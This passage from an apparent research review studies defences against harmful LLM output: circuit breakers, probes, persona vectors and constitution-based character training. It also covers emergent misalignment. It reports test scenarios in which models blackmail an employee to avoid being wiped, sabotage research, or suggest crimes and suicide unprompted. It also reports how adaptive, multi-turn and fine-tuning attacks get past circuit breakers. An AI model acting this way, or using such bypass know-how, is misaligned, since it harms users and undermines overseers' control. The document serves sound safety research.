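| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Circuit breakers reduced capability very little, whereas R2D2 scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Their main drawback was that models refused slightly more harmless requests.

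One of the ten attacks tested interfered directly with the activations tied to refusal. It succeeded 91.2% of the time against ordinary Llama-3 and 8.7% of the time after circuit-breaker training. This is the most telling evidence that circuit breakers work by disrupting harmful output. The protection held while refusal itself was under attack, so a stronger refusal mechanism is an unlikely explanation.

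Circuit breakers also reduced harmful actions. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful function calls, in which a model operates a tool such as an email program. In one, the user asks the model to email a woman and tell her that she has won $10 million and must reply to claim it. Llama-3 made the harmful calls in 58% of cases, and in 82% when they forced it to begin with a call. With circuit breakers, the rates were 8% and 14%, and the model's score on ordinary function calling rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. Instructing the original model to avoid harm lowered the rates only to 29% and 78%.

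Protection depended on which harmful texts were in the circuit breaker set. When Zou and colleagues divided these texts into six categories and trained a separate model on each, every model did best on its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to the others better than training on cybercrime did. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral. Developers therefore still have to foresee the kinds of harm they want to prevent, even though they don't have to foresee the attacks. For example, a model whose circuit breakers were trained only on text about hacking might still give instructions for burglary.

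### Detecting harm without rerouting it

If a model has recognisable internal states when it processes harmful text, a developer could detect those states without changing them. Zou and colleagues tried this with *harmfulness probes*, classifiers trained on the same two sets of text. The probe checks every token of the answer, and if it flags one, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. They set the probe's threshold so that it interrupted ordinary conversations about as often as the rerouted model refused them.

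Across five tests on Llama-3, average attack success was 32.6% with no defense, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral the figures were 80.6%, 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them, so these figures probably overstate how well the probes work. But a probe changes nothing inside the model, so the probes achieved most of the reduction while leaving the model's ability to write harmful text intact. A low attack success rate therefore can't show that rerouting removed that ability.

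A probe can also check the request instead of the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces Latent Guard, which uses the model's own representation of harm at the end of the user's message. It did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, and it kept working after training that made the model accept harmful requests. But it can only flag requests that the model represents as harmful, and the model sometimes fails to do so when a harmful request is reworded persuasively.

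Harm seems easier to detect in a model's answer than in the request. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed harm and refusal directions from both requests and the first 32 tokens of answers, and examined three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. One kind lowered the refusal signal in the request but left the harm signal high. PAIR did roughly the opposite, and CodeAttack lowered both. With the first two kinds, however, the model's internal states while answering looked much like those during ordinary harmful answers. The model represented the content as harmful while writing it, even when it had not represented the request that way. This matches Zou and colleagues' assumption that different attacks lead to the same internal states.

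CodeAttack was a partial exception, as its answers produced a weaker signal and formed a separate group. When Chua and colleagues retested circuit breakers on the same model, PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 11.7%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 27.7%. Rerouting was less effective against CodeAttack, whose answers looked less like ordinary harmful answers inside the model. Two attacks are a small sample, but the pattern fits the way the method works.

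Chua and colleagues' repair, HARC, trains a model so that its harm and refusal directions become active together, in both the request and the answer. The average success rate across four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, compared with 12.0% for circuit breakers. Like circuit breakers, HARC works partly on the states that occur during harmful output, but it uses them to trigger a refusal, so it could equally count as a repair of failed restraint. The success of acting on harmful output is therefore compatible with either diagnosis. The more specific evidence for intact ability is that protection continued when an attack had weakened refusal.

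### Whether the ability is gone

Zou and colleagues say they aim to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the best independent check in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing texts about potentially dangerous biology from some models' training data so that those models never learned the facts. They applied circuit breakers to other models after training, then tested all of them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

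At first the two approaches did about equally well. Then O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on unrelated encyclopaedia articles. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working and the biology answers came back, because rerouting had blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. The models trained without those facts still lacked them.

The advantage reversed in a second experiment. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the model the relevant summary with each one, so it only had to find the answer in the text. Models that had never learned the subject did well, but adding circuit breakers made them much worse. These models had no dangerous knowledge to suppress, so the circuit breakers must have been disrupting their processing of that kind of text. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied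 facts.

These were base models with no refusal training, so refusal can't explain any of the results. The experiments suggest that "ability" in the second diagnosis includes both knowing how to break into a house and being able to turn that knowledge into instructions. Circuit breakers act on the ability to produce instructions, and ordinary further training can restore it.

### Conversations that the breaker misses

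Later adaptive and multi-turn attacks got past the defence. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate against both published models. Bullwinkel and colleagues succeeded in 54.2% of multi-turn attacks on the Llama version, compared with 64.2% on the original Llama. Schwinn and Geisler add that the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers, since their attacks also succeeded every time against three other models, and that their test assumes access that outsiders have only to open models.

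Even without adaptive attacks, the benefit of circuit breakers varies widely between models. In Chua and colleagues' retest, average attack success on Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 63.2% to 50.9%, a much smaller drop than on Llama. They were testing circuit breakers as a rival to their own method, so better tuning might have helped, but the result is still evidence against the idea that circuit breakers transfer easily between models.

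The multi-turn failures are more informative. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful aims. The success rate dropped from 55.6% to 7.1% for one aim, but changed by less than ten percentage points for six others. The automated judges sometimes accepted answers that the researchers would not have counted, so the researchers carried out five successful conversations by hand and studied those closely.

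Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained probes to distinguish the model's internal states on Zou and colleagues' harmful texts from its states on the harmless ones. The probes classified new single exchanges correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then took the final harmful answer from each conversation and, without changing its wording, varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could see. As the model saw more of it, the probes generally classified a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. The steepest drop usually came with the first extra turn. The share rose sharply again when the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a blunt statement of the harmful aim.

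The same words can therefore produce a "harmful" state or a "benign" one, depending on what came before. The breaker did not trip because training had taught the model to break down in states like those of the circuit breaker set, and by the end of these conversations the model's states were more like those of the retain set.

Five conversations with one family of models are weak evidence, and the probes may have detected some difference other than harm. In a larger study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) examined three models under three kinds of multi-turn attack and found that harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on. But directions computed from multi-turn conversations separated the two best. Those computed from single requests were less reliable, and those computed from one kind of attack transferred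 unevenly to others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues applied probes trained on single exchanges to the tokens of the answer, while Husieva and Alvarez computed new directions from whole conversations and looked at the end of the user's messages. Both results could hold if a model does represent the harm in a long conversation, but in a form that a detector trained on single exchanges misses. In that case, adding multi-turn examples to the circuit breaker set could help. If the model instead represents the content as benign, more examples may not help much. Husieva and Alvarez found only correlations, which don't establish which explanation is right.

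This evidence is consistent with Zou and colleagues' argument that harmful output stays reachable when a repair blocks only some of the routes to it. Their own repair, circuit breakers, turned out to have this flaw. But the evidence contradicts their prediction that models with circuit breakers would produce little harmful output on request under any attack.

### Dishonesty, power-seeking and misaligned models

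Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could also reduce power-seeking and dishonesty, perhaps just by changing the circuit breaker set. They did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it would be that simple.

Lies, unlike burglary instructions, can't be recognised from the text alone. A model can write "I have saved your file" whether or not it saved the file. Rerouting could work only if the model's activations differed when it was lying and the training texts brought out that difference. A collection of written lies might not do so, since reading a false sentence doesn't necessarily put a model in the state it would be in while deceiving someone. Deleting the context helped with harmful instructions, but it would probably make matters worse here, because the sentence is a lie only in context.

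Power-seeking raises a similar problem for the retain set. A model that asks an administrator for wider access may be gathering power or doing its job. Suppose its activations are (3, 4) in both cases, so the same state belongs in both sets. Keeping the copy at (3, 4) gives a retain loss of 0 and a rerouting loss of 1, while moving it to (4, −3) cuts the rerouting loss to 0 but raises the retain loss to √50, or about 7.1, and no state brings both losses to 0. Training can separate the two cases only as far as the model already represents them differently.

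Zou and colleagues limit their claims to content that a model should never produce. Dishonest and power-seeking acts mostly fall outside that class, because whether they are harmful depends on the situation. In the function-call tests, a user had requested each harmful action. The results therefore show that the method can interrupt an agent carrying out harmful orders, but not that it can stop one that pursues power unprompted.

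There appears to be no published direct test, which would apply representation rerouting to a model known to have a harmful disposition and measure how much unrequested harm remained. The closest work acts on the internal states of misaligned models in other ways. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained a chosen set of internal features while a model trained on narrow bad examples that cause emergent misalignment. This suppressed the misalignment during one pass through the data, but it gradually returned with longer training, even when the penalty used to restrain the features was strong. The paper's favoured explanations are that the model came to use other directions in the same layer or rebuilt the behaviour in later layers.

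*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that were already misaligned and traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, some of which recurred across versions. Replacing the output of five heads in each version with the base model's output reduced misalignment more than doing the same to other heads in the same layers. So interfering with internal states can reduce unrequested harm, at least in small models. But this intervention restored a harmless model's activations, whereas rerouting moves activations away from harmful states without specifying a target.

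Circuit breakers have an advantage over refusal training here because they don't need a harmful request to trigger them. If the GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice had a circuit breaker trained on texts about illegal activities, the breaker might trip as the model began to suggest a bank robbery. It would be much less likely to trip on the incorrect car advice, because that looks like any other car advice and would resemble the retain set more than the circuit breaker set.

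The method therefore targets the process of producing certain content, regardless of who wants that content. Once Zou and colleagues had deleted the request from a training example, the burglary instructions that remained could have been an answer to a burglar or a suggestion that the model volunteered. The rerouting loss is the same in both cases because it compares only activations on the text. If the model was inclined towards harm, a working circuit breaker would stop it from finishing the instructions, but the model would still have the inclination and could act on it through any kind of output that the circuit breaker set did not cover.

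## The case for changing the character: persona and constitution training

Character retraining is meant to change the inclination towards harm that circuit breakers leave in place. A base model learns to write many characters before developers turn it into an assistant. Character retraining is based on the view that harm follows when the model answers as the wrong one.

Training or context can select a bad character. Training on incorrect car advice selected one that suggests bank robbery, and a user can select one by telling the model to answer as a professional burglar. Developers can also fail to specify the good character fully. If they train an assistant only on conversations and then give it control of an email account, it hasn't learned how to behave there and may do what its pretraining data suggests an AI would do.

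### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-4o began to suggest robberies after training on examples about cars. They used a sparse autoencoder to see what the training had changed inside the model. This is a network that splits the model's activations into simpler components called *features*. They trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining.

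The researchers gave 44 prompts to the model before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Some of these features might have risen without causing the misbehaviour, so the researchers tested each one by adding it to the original model's activations, at a strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They then selected the ten features that caused the most misbehaviour, one of which was the toxic persona.

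In pretraining text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona, which suggests that some of the harm models do when asked has the same source as some of the harm they do unasked. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the well-behaved ones.

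However, the model had more than one bad character. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and one is most active on long passages of mock advice. A model that gives dangerous advice may therefore be writing as a toxic character or a sarcastic one, and only the toxic character comes close to having harmful intent.

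Wang and colleagues argue that harm spreads because training on incorrect car advice makes that advice more probable by strengthening a character who would give it, and the character's other habits come with it. They found the same spread when they trained reasoning models by reinforcement, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. A score carries too little information to create a bad character, so the training probably strengthened one the model already had. Some of these models' written reasoning mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy" persona.

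The toxic persona feature also became more active before behaviour changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in the training data, broad misbehaviour appeared only once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. They caution that this was an easy case, since they knew which misbehaviour to look for and the training was short.

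As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the open-weight models they studied with features chosen at random from those that had shifted most. This almost never caused coherent misbehaviour. They also tried strengthening features that bad training had suppressed, and restoring the good character this way can evidently work as well as suppressing the bad one. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant's claims about its own role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

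Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, even when the documents were lightly edited into answers. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did produce misalignment, at rates of up to 10.8%, though the researchers could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style mattered more. They suggest that bad training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one.

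### How firmly the assistant holds its character

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler way to find persona directions in 2025 and called the results *persona vectors*. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to show its opposite. A second model discards answers that don't show the intended trait or don't make sense. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of remaining answers:

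v = h⁺ − h⁻.

If the averages are (4, 1) for evil answers and (1, 5) for harmless ones, v is (3, −4), which has length 5. To steer a model, researchers add a scaled copy of the vector to its activations h while it writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here μ is the typical length of the model's activations and c sets the steering strength. With μ = 10 and c = 0.2, steering adds the vector (1.2, −1.6) to the activations at every token.

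In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to find out when characters form. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect early, while the humour vector was still weak at the end. Vectors from these early copies could also steer the finished assistant.

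Post-training weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, mainly during the stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, but the vectors remained usable. This supports the idea that post-training selects among existing characters. It also suggests that a model with a retrained assistant character may still contain the evil one.

*The Assistant Axis* measures how firmly a model keeps to its assistant character. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to the average for the ordinary assistant. Adding it to the activations of base models, which have had no assistant training, made them write more like therapists and consultants. Much of the assistant's character therefore seems to come from helpful people in the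 pretraining text.

Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question asked plainly. Steering the model towards the assistant persona reduced the harm considerably and added few refusals. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism. The model kept answering as a better character, whereas a stronger refusal mechanism would have ended the conversation.

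Models also drifted from the assistant without any attack. In simulated conversations they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users were emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature. To limit this, the researchers used *activation capping*:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

In this formula, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest allowed position along it. Suppose τ is 5. If the activations are at 7, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. If they have drifted to 2, the min term is −3, so the formula adds 3v and returns them to 5.

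Capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Some of the remaining harm may arise because the axis measures how far the model has moved from the assistant, not which character it has moved to. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harm (0.39 to 0.52). The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character and recommends work on anchoring that character more deeply.

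### Training a character step by step

Maiya and colleagues published the first open method for this kind of training. They began by writing a constitution for each of 11 personas. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

The next stage, distillation, uses a larger model as a teacher. The teacher reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Training then makes the teacher's answer y⁺ more probable and the model's own answer y⁻ less probable. The main part of the loss is

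−log σ(β[(log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻))]),

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model now, σ is the S-shaped curve from earlier and β was 0.1. At the start both differences are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the log-probability of the teacher's answer rises by 10 and that of the model's own answer falls by 10, the loss drops to about 0.13.

In the last stage, introspection, the model wrote its own training data. It answered each of ten prompts about itself 1,000 times, and one of these prompts asked for a long encyclopaedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on all 12,000 texts. This training added details of the character that the constitution had left out.

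Researchers tested whether the traits went deeper than role-play by adding instructions to drop any act and answer as the model's real self. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only in their instructions often reverted to a generic assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, models with the full character training stayed in character most reliably.

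A second test started each conversation with a reply from the original model, then asked the retrained model to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines how many of a persona's answers it finds with how often its labels are right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

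These scores measure whether a character persists, not whether it is safe. One of the 11 personas, trained with the same procedure as the others, was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. If character training can make kindness robust, it can presumably make malice robust too. All three models were small (under 10 billion parameters), and the tests used ordinary questions that did not call for refusal.

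### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has reported the most direct use of character training as a repair. Its tests gave a model a fictional task and a harmful way to succeed at it. In one, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns from emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. In this report's terms, the blackmail may reflect a harmful disposition, but it falls short of harmful intent because the harm serves a goal.

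Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for such behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have spread from other parts of training, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model reverted to its *pretraining prior*, the expectations about AI it had absorbed from pretraining text. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They suggested that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

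One piece of evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI another name. The model seems to have moved away from the character Anthropic had trained. However, it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name change can't be the whole explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them, but this barely helped. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to respect human decisions, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses,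 but in the second it explained its ethical reasons more often. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across the tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
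| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset is the most striking because it differs so much from the tests. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and discusses how the people responsible might decide. Training on this dataset matched the best result from training on near-copies of the tests, with about a 28th of the data. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

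Much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

If the model had only lacked restraint, thousands of examples of restraint in nearly identical situations should have done more than cut the rate from 22% to 15%. But the better answers may have helped partly because they were new to the model. The first set consisted of its own ordinary responses, and a model learns little from text to which it already assigns high probability.

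They may also have differed in some superficial way. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Emergent Mirage* that such differences can mislead. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice, and a few good examples seemed to cure the model quickly. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. Kutasov and colleagues' results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain them, but the length of the answers might.

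They also tried to change the pretraining prior directly by training base models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the models a short round of ordinary chat training. With a large, carefully made mixture, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the AI's reasons and inner state as well as its actions.

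These experiments are the best support for the idea that the character is underspecified, because the models improved even though the later training stayed the same. The gains also survived reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the models harmless. Claude still didn't fully identify with the character. It gave different answers when asked about its own beliefs than when asked about Claude's beliefs, and the gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

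Variety in the training also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their safety conversations, behaviour on the tests improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

A comparison of two released models suggests why the unfamiliar data matters, though the models differ in other ways and this wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer character training and no near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its other training rewards cheating.

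### Overtraining as a rival explanation

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) doubt that emergent misalignment reveals a bad character. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they argue that it is a side effect of training a model for too long. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared their completions of unfinished sentences with those of the same models trained on secure code. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them when trained on insecure code.

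Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had over 200 billion parameters. Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In the seven runs where it appeared, the last checkpoint before misalignment had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping there would have avoided the measured harm. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't inspect checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they trained it at a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

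Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical experiment limits the argument. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the training. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless advice to patients is already close to the harms their test measures.

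Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found results that fit poorly with the overtraining explanation, though they did not present them as a reply to it. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as models fitted the bad examples more closely. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, but none meaningfully reduced general harm while fitting the examples equally well. For this kind of data, models seem to become broadly harmful as they learn the task, rather than afterwards.

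Early stopping may also hide a change that has already begun. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o rose while the misalignment score was still zero, and the same could be true of a checkpoint chosen for its clean score. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein report that under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. However, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its version trained on secure code. When harm appears also doesn't show what causes it, since long training could be what strengthens a bad character.

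### Loss of persona coherence

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The models' answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

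Repeated answers also became less consistent. The paper's measure of stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure training and 60% after secure training, so most of the instability came from further training of any kind. General knowledge did not fall detectably, so a simple loss of ability is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

Costa and Vicente then looked for the same change inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 personas and estimated how many independent directions the differences between them occupied. Their measure is the participation ratio,

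PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If four directions each have a variation of 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one has 7 and the other three have 1 each, it falls to 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation now lies along a single direction. Moving every persona equally towards a villain would not change the ratio at all. At the model's last layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a point.

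The models' moral answers are also hard to explain with a simple villain persona. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness fell. In the models trained on insecure code, these and most other ratings stayed high. This looks more like a character that no longer distinguishes between moral concerns than one that has turned cruel.

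The evidence that the model selects a character is still stronger in one respect, because it comes from interventions. Adding a single feature produces harmful answers and subtracting it removes much of the harm, whereas nobody has yet shown that reducing the number of persona dimensions causes harmful answers. The internal measurements also come from one model, with one training run of each kind. Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both select a darker character and lose coherence, and suggest that the toxic persona feature might reflect a failure to keep characters coherent.

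If a model has selected the wrong character, constitution training can help return it to the right one by describing that character in detail. The description may not be enough if the model can no longer keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful data while keeping its answers in other personas close to the original. If the assistant still became harmful, selection alone could explain the harm.

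## What a model does without its refusals

An ordinary chatbot could have a harmful character that goes unnoticed because its refusals suppress it. If so, removing the refusals should make the model suggest burglary to people who asked about something else, as well as write burglary instructions on request. A model with no such character should comply with more harmful requests once its refusals are removed, but suggest harm unprompted about as often as before.

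This test is limited because refusals respond to requests and can't, on their own, do much to restrain harm that nobody requested. If a harmful character has been hidden, safety training as a whole probably hid it, since that training also affects what a model does without being asked. The most useful comparison is therefore with a model that never had safety training.

### A GPT-4o that answers everything

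For internal testing, OpenAI trained a *helpful-only model*, one that answers every request. It filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of GPT-4o's example conversations, then rewarded the model for answering every query.

Wang and colleagues gave the model the 44 prompts they had used on their misaligned models. The prompts include requests for health advice and quick ways to make money, and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control people or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a desire for more power.

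The helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment across the 44 prompts. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Most of the rest were reckless instructions for dangerous activities or unsolicited lists of insults. Wang and colleagues found no general misalignment across the other questions.

Users didn't ask for the harm in these answers, and some are as dangerous as anything the misaligned models wrote. But a model with a broadly harmful character would presumably give such answers on more than a few subjects. Wang and colleagues suspect that the helpful-only training caused the problem. It had taught the model to provide cruel insults and instructions for self-harm when users asked for them, and the model may have started to offer them unasked.

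The model's unprompted output matched what it had learned, which supports this explanation, though not decisively. Safety training also covers insults and self-harm, so a tendency that it normally suppresses could appear on the same subjects. The experiment can't separate the two possibilities because OpenAI trained the helpful-only model to answer, and rewarding a model for writing cruel insults may change more than its willingness to refuse.

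Further training could make the narrow problem worse. Training on harmless human-written data, or on coding examples that cheat on tests, raised the helpful-only model's score up to threefold, but most of the harmful answers were still of the same kinds. After training on human-written data, the helpful-only model gave misaligned answers while staying coherent, whereas the safety-trained GPT-4o gave them only when its answers had also become incoherent. Safety training therefore seems to have provided some protection, at least against these particular harms.

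### Learning harm with and without safety training

Wang and colleagues then trained the helpful-only GPT-4o on the same sets of bad advice and insecure code that had made the safety-trained version misaligned. It became about as misaligned as that version, with a nearly identical pattern of bad behaviour, so the bad examples had their effect whether or not the model had learned to refuse. If safety training were the main thing preventing broad malice in GPT-4o, the helpful-only version should have ended up clearly worse.

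A high score after bad training does not always mean that harm has spread beyond the subject of the training. Nearly a quarter of the 44 prompts concern health, so a model trained on bad health advice could give harmful answers to those without any broader change. Training on bad car advice doesn't raise this problem, because a harmful answer such as a suggestion to rob a bank is unrelated to cars. Orgad and colleagues, who measured emergent misalignment in their study of pruning harmful parameters, counted only answers outside the subject of the bad examples.

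Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a helpful-only version of it for incorrect answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the original. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's.

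A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model chooses between a harmful and a harmless answer, and one parameter controls the probability p of the harmful one. When training copies a harmful example, the push towards harm is proportional to

1 − p.

When training rewards the model's own harmful answers, the average push is proportional to

p(1 − p),

because the model has to write such an answer before a grader can reward it. Imagine that the safety-trained model writes one 0.1% of the time and the helpful-only model 5% of the time. Copying pushes the two almost equally hard, at 0.999 and 0.95. Under reinforcement learning the figures are about 0.001 and 0.048, so the helpful-only model gets a push nearly 48 times as strong.

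These probabilities are invented, and real training involves far more than two answers. But the calculation fits both results without assuming that the helpful-only model had a hidden harmful character. If a model tries harmful answers more often, a faulty reward has more of them to reinforce. Restraint can then prevent a harmful disposition from forming, rather than hold back one that already exists. The comparison is imperfect, since the helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some domains.

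### Compliance without malice

A developer can also remove refusals from a finished model by training it on examples of harmful compliance. Betley, Tan and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 (published in *Nature*, January 2026), compared such models with models trained on insecure code. The compliant models accepted harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code models, which still tended to refuse them. But the insecure-code models gave far more misaligned answers to open questions that did not ask for harm.

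How often they did so depends on the questions. The best-known figure, that the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, overstates how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. But the effect is real. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with 240 unfinished sentences of their own, written so as not to invite harm, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points, and by 23.1 points on a separate test of deception.

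The contrast is hard to explain if refusals normally hold back a harmful character. The compliant models had lost much of their restraint but showed little of that character, while the insecure-code models showed more of it despite keeping much of their restraint. For example, the compliant model could give burglary instructions to a user who asked for them, while the insecure-code model might refuse that user but suggest a crime to someone who only said they were bored.

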